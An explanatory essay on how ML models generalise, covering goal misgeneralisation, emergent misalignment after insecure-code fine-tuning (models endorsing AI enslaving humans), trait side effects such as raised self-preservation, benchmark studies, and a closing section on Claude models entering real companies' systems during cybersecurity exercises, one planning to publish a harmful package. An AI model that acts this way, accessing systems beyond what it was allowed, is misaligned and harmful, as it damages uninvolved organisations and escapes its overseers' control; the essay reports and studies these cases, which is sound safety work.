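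The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included the penalties, so it could in principle have stopped following and searched for the right order. But its training partners had always used the right order, so it had never needed to learn to stop following a partner after a penalty. The agent's creators suggested training with a wider range of partners.

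Shah and colleagues also tested the agent with its view upside down. It got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure of capability did little harm because an agent that does nothing scores about zero. Following the wrong partner did more harm because the agent could still find its way around obstacles. Researchers call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

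Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for it. Let τ be the path an agent takes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over policies that head for some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that only react to what is in front of them. On a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that paths were goal-directed when they led to a goal's old position after the goal had moved. It gave about 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in more complex environments.

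Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little extra training. The network need not represent a goal internally, so "goal" here describes what the behaviour achieves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

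This kind of failure is harder for an overseer to notice than incompetence. An agent that gets stuck clearly needs attention, but one that reaches the end of a level looks successful unless somebody checks whether it has the coin.

### From insecure code to unrelated questions

The CoinRun agent missed a difference that people find obvious. Language models can also carry a behaviour into situations that people would not call similar. This can happen after fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

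Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

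The researchers ran three comparisons to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce a similar effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The effect also did not appear when the training examples kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suggest that the intention implied by the answers matters, as well as the code.

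The effect was stronger when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings or in JSON, a data format, which made the answers look more like the training examples. Some models showed misalignment with the Python format but not on ordinary questions. A developer who tested only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss the problem.

Stopping training early did not seem to be a solution. In repeated runs with another model, the tendency to give harmful answers began to diverge from that of the secure-code models after about 40 training steps. The model was already learning its coding task by then but kept improving afterwards, so stopping early enough to avoid the harmful answers would also have left it worse at the task.

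### Does training select a persona?

Pretraining texts are by and about many kinds of people and characters. A popular explanation is that the model can continue a text as any of these personas, and that later training makes some of them more likely than others. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to hand over flawed code without a warning. On this view, fine-tuning on such code therefore favours a malicious persona, which also answers other questions maliciously.

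*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence for this from inside a model. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. The paper identifies a few directions in this space that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated domains share. When the researchers removed, throughout fine-tuning, the part of the activations that lay along these directions, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. The directions therefore appear to help cause the misalignment.

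In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of such personas. The documents that best matched the relevant features included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The form of the training data therefore matters as well as its content.

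### Distance from the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation by similarity. They measured similarity in the model's own activations before fine-tuning. If a is the point for a new prompt and c is the average point for the prompts in the fine-tuning data, the distance is

d(a, c) = 1 − (a · c)/(|a||c|)

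The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a and c, so a prompt is close to the training data when it lies in nearly the same direction. In two dimensions, with c = (4, 3), a prompt at (3, 4) is at distance 0.04 and a prompt at (−3, 4) is at distance 1.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested 822 prompts with 12 combinations of model and dataset. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions would bring out misaligned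 answers.

The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which cancels much of the noise. They also reported the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest, although it held in many other layers too. In three of the four datasets, all but the insecure code, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer were also closer to the training data, so this freedom may explain part of the relationship.

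An experiment on the format of the training data supports the similarity explanation more directly. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Ordinary questions resemble requests for advice more than programming tasks, so if the explanation is right, training on the code versions should affect the answers to those questions less. It did, and the rate of misalignment differed between the two formats by 52.5% on average.

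Distance can predict where a behaviour will appear, but it does not explain why the behaviour is harmful. Betley and colleagues' secure-code models were trained on similar programming requests and did not become misaligned, so the difference must come from the answers. The persona explanation accounts for this difference.

Li and colleagues object that fine-tuning is not equivalent to a complete change of character, because when they used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on distance from the fine-tuning data. They also found that the average direction of misalignment in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the direction in one fine-tuned on insecure code. These results count against a single evil persona that takes over everywhere, but they are consistent with fine-tuning making a persona more likely mainly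 in contexts that resemble the training data.

A model can learn a behaviour from training data in which a reader would see no sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

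### How training one trait changes others

If researchers understood how behaviour spreads, they should be able to predict it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. They induced each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation
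- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for answers that showed more of the trait

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which had not been trained to act as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B received all four treatments. After each treatment, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on all 24 traits, so the researchers could see how inducing one trait changed the other 23.

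A change from 95 to 99 can mean more than a change from 50 to 54, because little room is left at the top of the scale. The researchers therefore converted each score s to a fraction q = (s + 0.5)/101 and then to ln(q/(1 − q)). After this conversion, moving from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as moving from 50 to 54. They averaged the results over the test questions, divided by the standard deviation, and subtracted the model's value before treatment.

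The unintended changes caused by fine-tuning were typically about a quarter the size of the intended one (median ratio 0.27). They tended to be larger when the intended change was larger. The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the unintended changes.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
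| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

No single predictor dominated. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in rank unexplained (1 − 0.71²), and a developer has to fine-tune other models first to get that forecast. Trying a system prompt takes much less work and gives a moderately good forecast.

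Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could read the tests and scoring instructions but not the results. The researchers gave it several theories to reason from, but none clearly improved its forecasts over those it made without a theory. Its task was also harder than it appears from the table, because it made one forecast for all three models. The average correlation between the models' actual changes was only about 0.69, so no single forecast could have matched all of them perfectly.

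Much of the change did not depend on the trait the researchers were trying to induce. Fine-tuning often made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to claim sentience, less likely to refuse harmful requests and less caring towards the user. These shifts closely followed the differences between the model and its base version. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly undoes the training that made the model an assistant.

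Some harmless-sounding traits had worrying side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10. Based on human psychology, we would expect cooperation to reduce such compliance. The example answers may partly explain these side effects, because an answer written to show one trait usually gives cues about others.

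Hunter and colleagues think the persona explanation is broadly right but far from complete. Traits changed together in groups that partly resembled those found in people. Narcissism, for example, changed along with risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. But if training only selected a persona, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait should have similar side effects, and the correlation between their side effects was only 0.42.

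The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They used one model to score the answers, although a second model's scores closely matched on a sample. Larger models may behave differently. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless trait.

### Does success on one shifted test carry over to another?

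Repeating a safety test helps only if the test resembles the conditions the model will meet. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar data also does well on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge how two sentences are logically related, such as whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned each model on small samples from one of two datasets, MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on the other dataset and six more.

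After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model was right 86.0% of the time on MNLI but only 49.7% on the PAWS dataset, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS. On the SciTail dataset, OPT did better, scoring 76.8% to OLMo2's 60.7%. Which model seems to generalise better therefore depends on whether they are compared on PAWS or SciTail.

Scores on two shifted tests may rise together just because the model is getting better at the task overall. To remove this effect, the researchers saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and predicted each copy's score on a shifted test from its score on familiar data. Suppose a copy is 80% accurate on familiar data, and copies at that level usually score 60% on test A and 55% on test B. If this copy scores 66% and 59%, it differs from the predictions by +6 and +4 points. These differences are called residuals, and the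 correlation between the two sets of residuals shows whether copies that do unusually well on A also tend to do unusually well on B.

Boglioni and colleagues found that, for the models they studied, a good result on one shifted test did not reliably predict how a model would do on another. Results on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the relationship was no more consistent in larger models. The study covers only one language task and models with up to 32 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may be more consistent.

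## Language models on familiar problems with one detail changed

Boglioni and colleagues moved their models to whole new datasets, which differ from the old ones in many ways. A narrower test takes a problem that was probably in the model's training data and changes one condition so that the right answer changes. Because most of the wording stays the same, a model that answers by resemblance will tend to give the old answer instead of working through the conditions to reach the new one.

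### The Monty Hall problem with a forgetful host

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three closed doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. In 300 games, the first pick hides the car about 100 times, and switching then loses. In the other 200 or so, the host has to leave the car's door closed, so switching wins. Switching therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning.

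Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is. He opens one of the other two doors at random, and it happens to show a goat. In the 100 games where the contestant has already picked the car, the host always shows a goat. In the other 200, he shows a goat half the time and the car half the time. He therefore shows a goat in 200 games in total, and switching wins in 100 of them. The chance of winning by switching is one half, so switching makes no difference.

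A model that still recommends switching for a two-thirds chance of winning has given the answer to the original Monty Hall problem. A different wrong answer, such as one quarter, would show only that the model had made a mistake. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the forgetful host is a fairly well-known variation and may have appeared in the model's training data too.

A tester can check whether familiarity caused the error by rewording the altered puzzle so that it no longer resembles the original, for example as a story about three drawers and a careless clerk. If the model solves the reworded version but not the one with doors and goats, it can do the reasoning and the familiar wording misled it. If it fails both, the altered puzzle may be too hard. Agents can make a similar mistake outside puzzles, when a real system looks like a practice exercise.

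### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It uses 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned these into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each question. They then tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

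They also added conditions to questions. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In a longer version, the rate drops again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which lowers the total to $18.

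In another set of questions, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is the reverse of the Monty Hall error, because the right answer stays the same and the model changes its answer. Image networks also make both kinds of mistake.

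The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
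| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason formally. The large falls in the last column are the best evidence for this, because the irrelevant clause adds no necessary steps. The other columns are weaker evidence. New names and numbers made little difference to some models. Extra conditions make a question harder as well as less familiar, and people also make more mistakes on longer problems.

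### Objections to the statistics

The fall from the first column to the second may be partly chance. Phi-3-mini fell 4.3 points, from an original score of 85.0% to its average over 50 sets of new questions. Those 50 scores had a standard deviation of 2.94, so the standard error of their average is 2.94/√50, or about 0.42. If the original score is treated as exact, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, the fall is about ten standard errors and almost certainly real.

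But the 85.0% comes from only 100 questions, which gives it a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points. A test that allows for this puts the fall at about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues for a test of this kind, using the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues as a case study. They accept in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions, but they defend their own.

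The second calculation also has a weakness, because it treats the original and new questions as unrelated samples although the new ones are variations on the same 100 problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 open-weight models with a method that gives each question its own effect. It argues that the reported falls are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, but it identifies some specific failures.

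None of this explains a fall from 80.7% to 18.0%. Another possible explanation is that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader may reasonably assume that the small kiwis matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested something close to this by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution did not use. Llama3-8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse, so this assumption is unlikely to be the whole explanation for those two models.

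Some errors are hard to justify under any reading of the question. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291 at current prices, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

These figures describe models from 2024, and even then the strongest model did far better than the small ones. People still cite them as evidence about language models in general. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, written out of frustration with this habit, retested frontier models from 2026 and reports finding no earlier follow-up work that explicitly showed the old results no longer held. The tests with rare programming languages described below give more detailed evidence about the newer models.

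### Separating rules from examples

A wrong answer to an altered problem suggests that the model relied on the problem's resemblance to a familiar one, but the tester seldom knows what was in the training data. Researchers who train their own networks can control that data. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a method from cognitive psychology, where an exemplar is a remembered example.

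Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two invented categories, "dax" and "fep". Green objects are daxes, purple ones are feps, and shape is irrelevant. The test object is always a green circle, but the training examples differ between three conditions:

- In *cue conflict*, the learner sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple circle (fep). Colour and shape predict the category equally well, so its answer shows which feature it prefers.
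- In *zero shot*, it sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep). It has never met a circle, but colour is the only feature that separates the examples.
- In *partial exposure*, it sees both diamonds and also the purple circle (fep).

Partial exposure separates the two ways of answering. A learner that looks for the simplest rule uses colour, because feps come in both shapes, and answers "dax". A learner that compares whole objects has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on exemplars by subtracting a network's accuracy after partial exposure from its accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A learner that uses the rule scores zero, because seeing the purple circle does not change its answer.

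The researchers applied this to film reviews, training a small network to classify them as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews, all of which contained it. The researchers then added reviews containing the word to the training set, but from only one of the two classes. Accuracy on reviews from the other class that contained the word fell to 30.1%, a drop of 54 percentage points. The network's earlier rule also fitted the added reviews, but the network began to use the word "film" to predict the class.

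The same thing happened with photographs of faces. A network trained to recognise men, without any examples of blond men, correctly classified 60.2% of blond men. When the researchers removed the photographs of blond women from the training data, accuracy on blond men rose to 75.1%. Extra data can therefore do harm if it covers only some combinations of features, as adding a second hospital sometimes did. Making the networks wider or deeper did not change their reliance on exemplars. However, the networks were small by current standards, and each learned a single task.

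Using exemplars can help, because a learner that applies one rule everywhere will make mistakes on rare exceptions such as the cartons in the chiller drawer.

Arithmetic can also help distinguish a network that has learned a general procedure from one that relies on similar sums. Suppose a researcher trains a network to add two-digit numbers but leaves out every sum in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. A procedure that adds column by column and carries the ten works as well on the omitted sums as on the others. A network that relies on similar sums has few useful examples for 47 + 55. If only the first number changes, the nearest sums it has seen are 39 + 55 = 94 and 61 + 55 = 116, which leave 21 possible answers between them.

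Leaving out sums at random would be a much weaker test. The network would probably have seen 46 + 55 = 101 and 48 + 55 = 103, so it could answer 47 + 55 by choosing the only whole number between those two results. Most held-out tests choose their examples at random, so a high score on one is compatible with either explanation.

### When varied training produces a rule

Networks can also learn something closer to a rule. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated when this happens by training small transformers from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary words. The right continuation of "cup tree tree moon fish" is "fish", because the first three words have the pattern ABB. For "cup tree cup moon fish", the answer is "moon", because the pattern is ABA.

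In some versions, the researchers linked words to roles. When the link was complete, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could then get every training example right without learning the pattern, by learning a separate rule for each word: if the third word is "tree", repeat the fifth word, and if it is "cup", repeat the fourth. At test time the researchers swapped the two halves of the vocabulary, so "tree" now appeared in role A and its rule gave the wrong answer.

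With a vocabulary of 100 words and a full link, the networks did well on new examples of the familiar kind but failed when the roles were reversed. With larger vocabularies, they passed the reversed test however strong the link had been. A larger vocabulary seems to have made the rule, comparing the third word with the first two, easier to learn than the shortcut. The shortcut was just as accurate in training with 10,000 words as with 100, but a network would have had to learn it separately for each word, whereas the rule takes the same steps for any vocabulary.

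A larger vocabulary helped here even though it never provided a counterexample, whereas more CoinRun levels of the same kind would not have helped the agent. This may be because a list of habits grows with the number of words, while the CoinRun shortcut stays just as simple however many levels there are.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the networks. They estimated the part of the activations that represented role A or role B, swapped one for the other, and measured how often the network switched to the answer that the opposite pattern required. They call this the flip rate. When the networks first became accurate, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, using ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%.

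The network's design mattered less than the researchers expected. A plain network without attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating words to one another, also reached a flip rate of 100%. Surprisingly, with 50 words, a network with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96.2% when it first became accurate, while one with 86 million had a flip rate of 0%. The larger network became accurate sooner by using word statistics, and its high accuracy did not show that it lacked the more general mechanism, which it developed only after much longer training.

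The results suggest that varied data can lead a network to learn a rule, but they cannot show how often this happens in a large language model. Li and Webb's networks learned one kind of puzzle from data whose variety the researchers controlled exactly. A large model learns from a mixture of sources and then goes through further training. Its data can be varied in one respect and narrow in another. For example, the data may include millions of words in every grammatical role but only a few dozen versions of a famous puzzle, nearly all with the same kind of host.

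The mechanism also matched only part of what researchers have found in large models, because the small networks inferred the pattern in a similar way but applied it differently. Even a model that contains a general mechanism may not use it when a familiar answer is available.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

Changing the programming language can make a problem's solution look less familiar without changing the problem. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked models to solve the problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages designed as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a tape of memory cells. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. All five languages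 can in principle express any computation that Python can.

About 685,000 GitHub repositories are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two esoteric languages. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model scored above 11.2% in any esoteric language with any prompting method. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page gives different headline figures, about 90% for Python and 3.8% for the esoteric languages, but the gap is similarly large.

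The gap can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because these languages are hard as well as rare. An experienced programmer with a manual would also take much longer to sort a list in Brainfuck than in Python. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that rarity and exotic syntax compound each other. However, the errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, a language laid out on a two-dimensional grid, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, and its mistakes were more often in the logic. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts broke the language's basic rules and never ran.

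A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to coding agents (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The agents could save files, run programs as often as they liked, and submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the number of tagged GitHub repositories in the first row.

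| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | 125 | 11 | 86 | 2,028 | |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, best result in the first study | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh as an agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
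| GPT-5.4 mini as an agent | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 as an agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4's average score rose from 5.0% to 99.7%, so the first study's low scores were not a fixed limit on what it could do with these languages. A language's rarity also stops predicting its difficulty once agents can test their programs. Every agent did worse on Brainfuck than on Whitespace, even though Brainfuck has about 16 times as many repositories.

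### How the agents succeeded

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse the same code for every addition, instead of keeping track of positions on the tape.

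When Sharma and colleagues forbade this technique, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's 29 is still nearly six times the five it had solved in the first study. Running and correcting programs many times probably explains much of that difference, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given written advice based on Opus 4.6's approach. A small library of working Python code, without any solutions, raised its total to 64. The same library raised Haiku 4.5's total only from 4 to 7. Unlimited test runs also did little for the weakest agents, so an agent needs some skill to benefit from feedback.

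This behaviour combines the two ways of answering. A program that generates Brainfuck for any addition is a rule, and it works on numbers the agent has never seen. But the agent wrote that program by turning an unfamiliar task into Python, which it knew extremely well. Each test run also gave it new evidence of how the language behaved, whereas a model that has to answer at once must rely on what it learned in training.

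Scores on familiar benchmarks did little to predict these differences. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects, the six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another. Kimi K2.5 scored higher on it than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but came last on the rare languages. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were strictly new to the agents, because the makers of the strongest models don't publish their training data.

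### Games with unknown rules

Sharma and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, as close in spirit to their own test, except that the player has to infer how an unfamiliar game works instead of reading a specification. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best frontier model at the March release scored 0.50%.

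The scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has available as it works.

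The second score helps explain the first, though it was not a further gain over time. Both scores came from the same model weights, so much of what the model lacked on the Standard harness was probably a good way to keep track of a long game. As with the coding agents, the surrounding software strongly affected how well the model handled an unfamiliar task.

### Rules or wider coverage?

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may have happened because newer models are better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because their training covered more tasks that resemble the games. Once a benchmark is public, developers can generate thousands of similar games to train on. A hidden test game would still be new in that no model had been trained on it, but the training data might contain close neighbours of it, as it would for a sum left out at random.

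The two explanations can both be true. In Li and Webb's experiments, wider training coverage led models to learn the rule, so evidence that a developer trained on similar games would not show that the model had only learned to match them. The relevant evidence is how the model performs beyond the range its training covered.

One test would use new games that people find equally hard but that lie at different distances from the training data. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the games overall. If the first solves 90% of the nearest third, 60% of the middle third and 30% of the most distant third, its success depends on having trained on similar games. If the second solves 60% of each third, it has probably learned something more general. The result depends on how the tester measures distance, because games that look different to people may have the same structure for the model.

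A developer could run a more decisive experiment by training two copies of a model, one with a whole family of games and one without it. This would be a larger version of the experiment with the missing block of sums. If both copies did equally well on that family, resemblance to those games could not explain the success. If the second copy did much worse, even with the same harness and number of attempts, the gain would have come mainly from covering those games in training. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, but after its training has ended they can write new games that reverse a regularity found in all the public ones.

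## Claude models that took real systems for an exercise

An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one can act on the mistake, rather than just give a wrong answer as a model might to an altered puzzle. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, mostly because they took those systems to be part of the exercise.

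The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from another machine. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. It described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

### The two reviews

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review that began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

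In August Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four. By then Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many from training and from unrelated tests. The first pass of this wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found nothing else as serious.

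| Model | Runs | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | An outside party's system and one person's personal information | The model used up its text allowance |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's database, with several hundred rows of real data | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems that installed its software, and a security company's database | The session timed out |
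| Internal research model | 1 | One company's systems | The model stopped by itself |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often the models make this mistake when they have the chance, because a model could make it only if the connection was open and its search led to a real system.

### How each model read the evidence

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run on the intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the website and its users were real, but concluded that the company must belong to the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network.

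Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcript and asked Opus 4.7 what the system was. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the system belonged to a real company that had agreed to take part, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The model therefore rated the system as probably real, and its error was about whether the company had given permission. Its reasoning raised that question in only 1.5% of replays.

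Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It noticed that the registry's sign-up checks looked like those of the real internet. It wrote that, if they were real, publishing the package would be an attack on the real world, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the systems' security certificates, although they were genuine, and because the systems showed a date in 2026.

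The date was a poor reason to take a real system for an exercise. People always use a model after its training data end, so a later date than the model is used to is no evidence of whether a system is real. The date column in the electricity records likewise always differs between training and runtime. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a model reasoned that the year was really 2025 and that certificates from 2026 must therefore be fake.

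After this, Mythos 5 hardly reconsidered. When security companies' automatic scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The internal research model checked more carefully. The exercise had shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It used about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, considering whether this internet was real. The certificates matched genuine ones, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, and that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the task and stopped.

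The model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when the company name was made up, so the real name mattered but was seldom enough to make it stop. If every further ten actions had the same independent chance of a stop, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The chance would be lower if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

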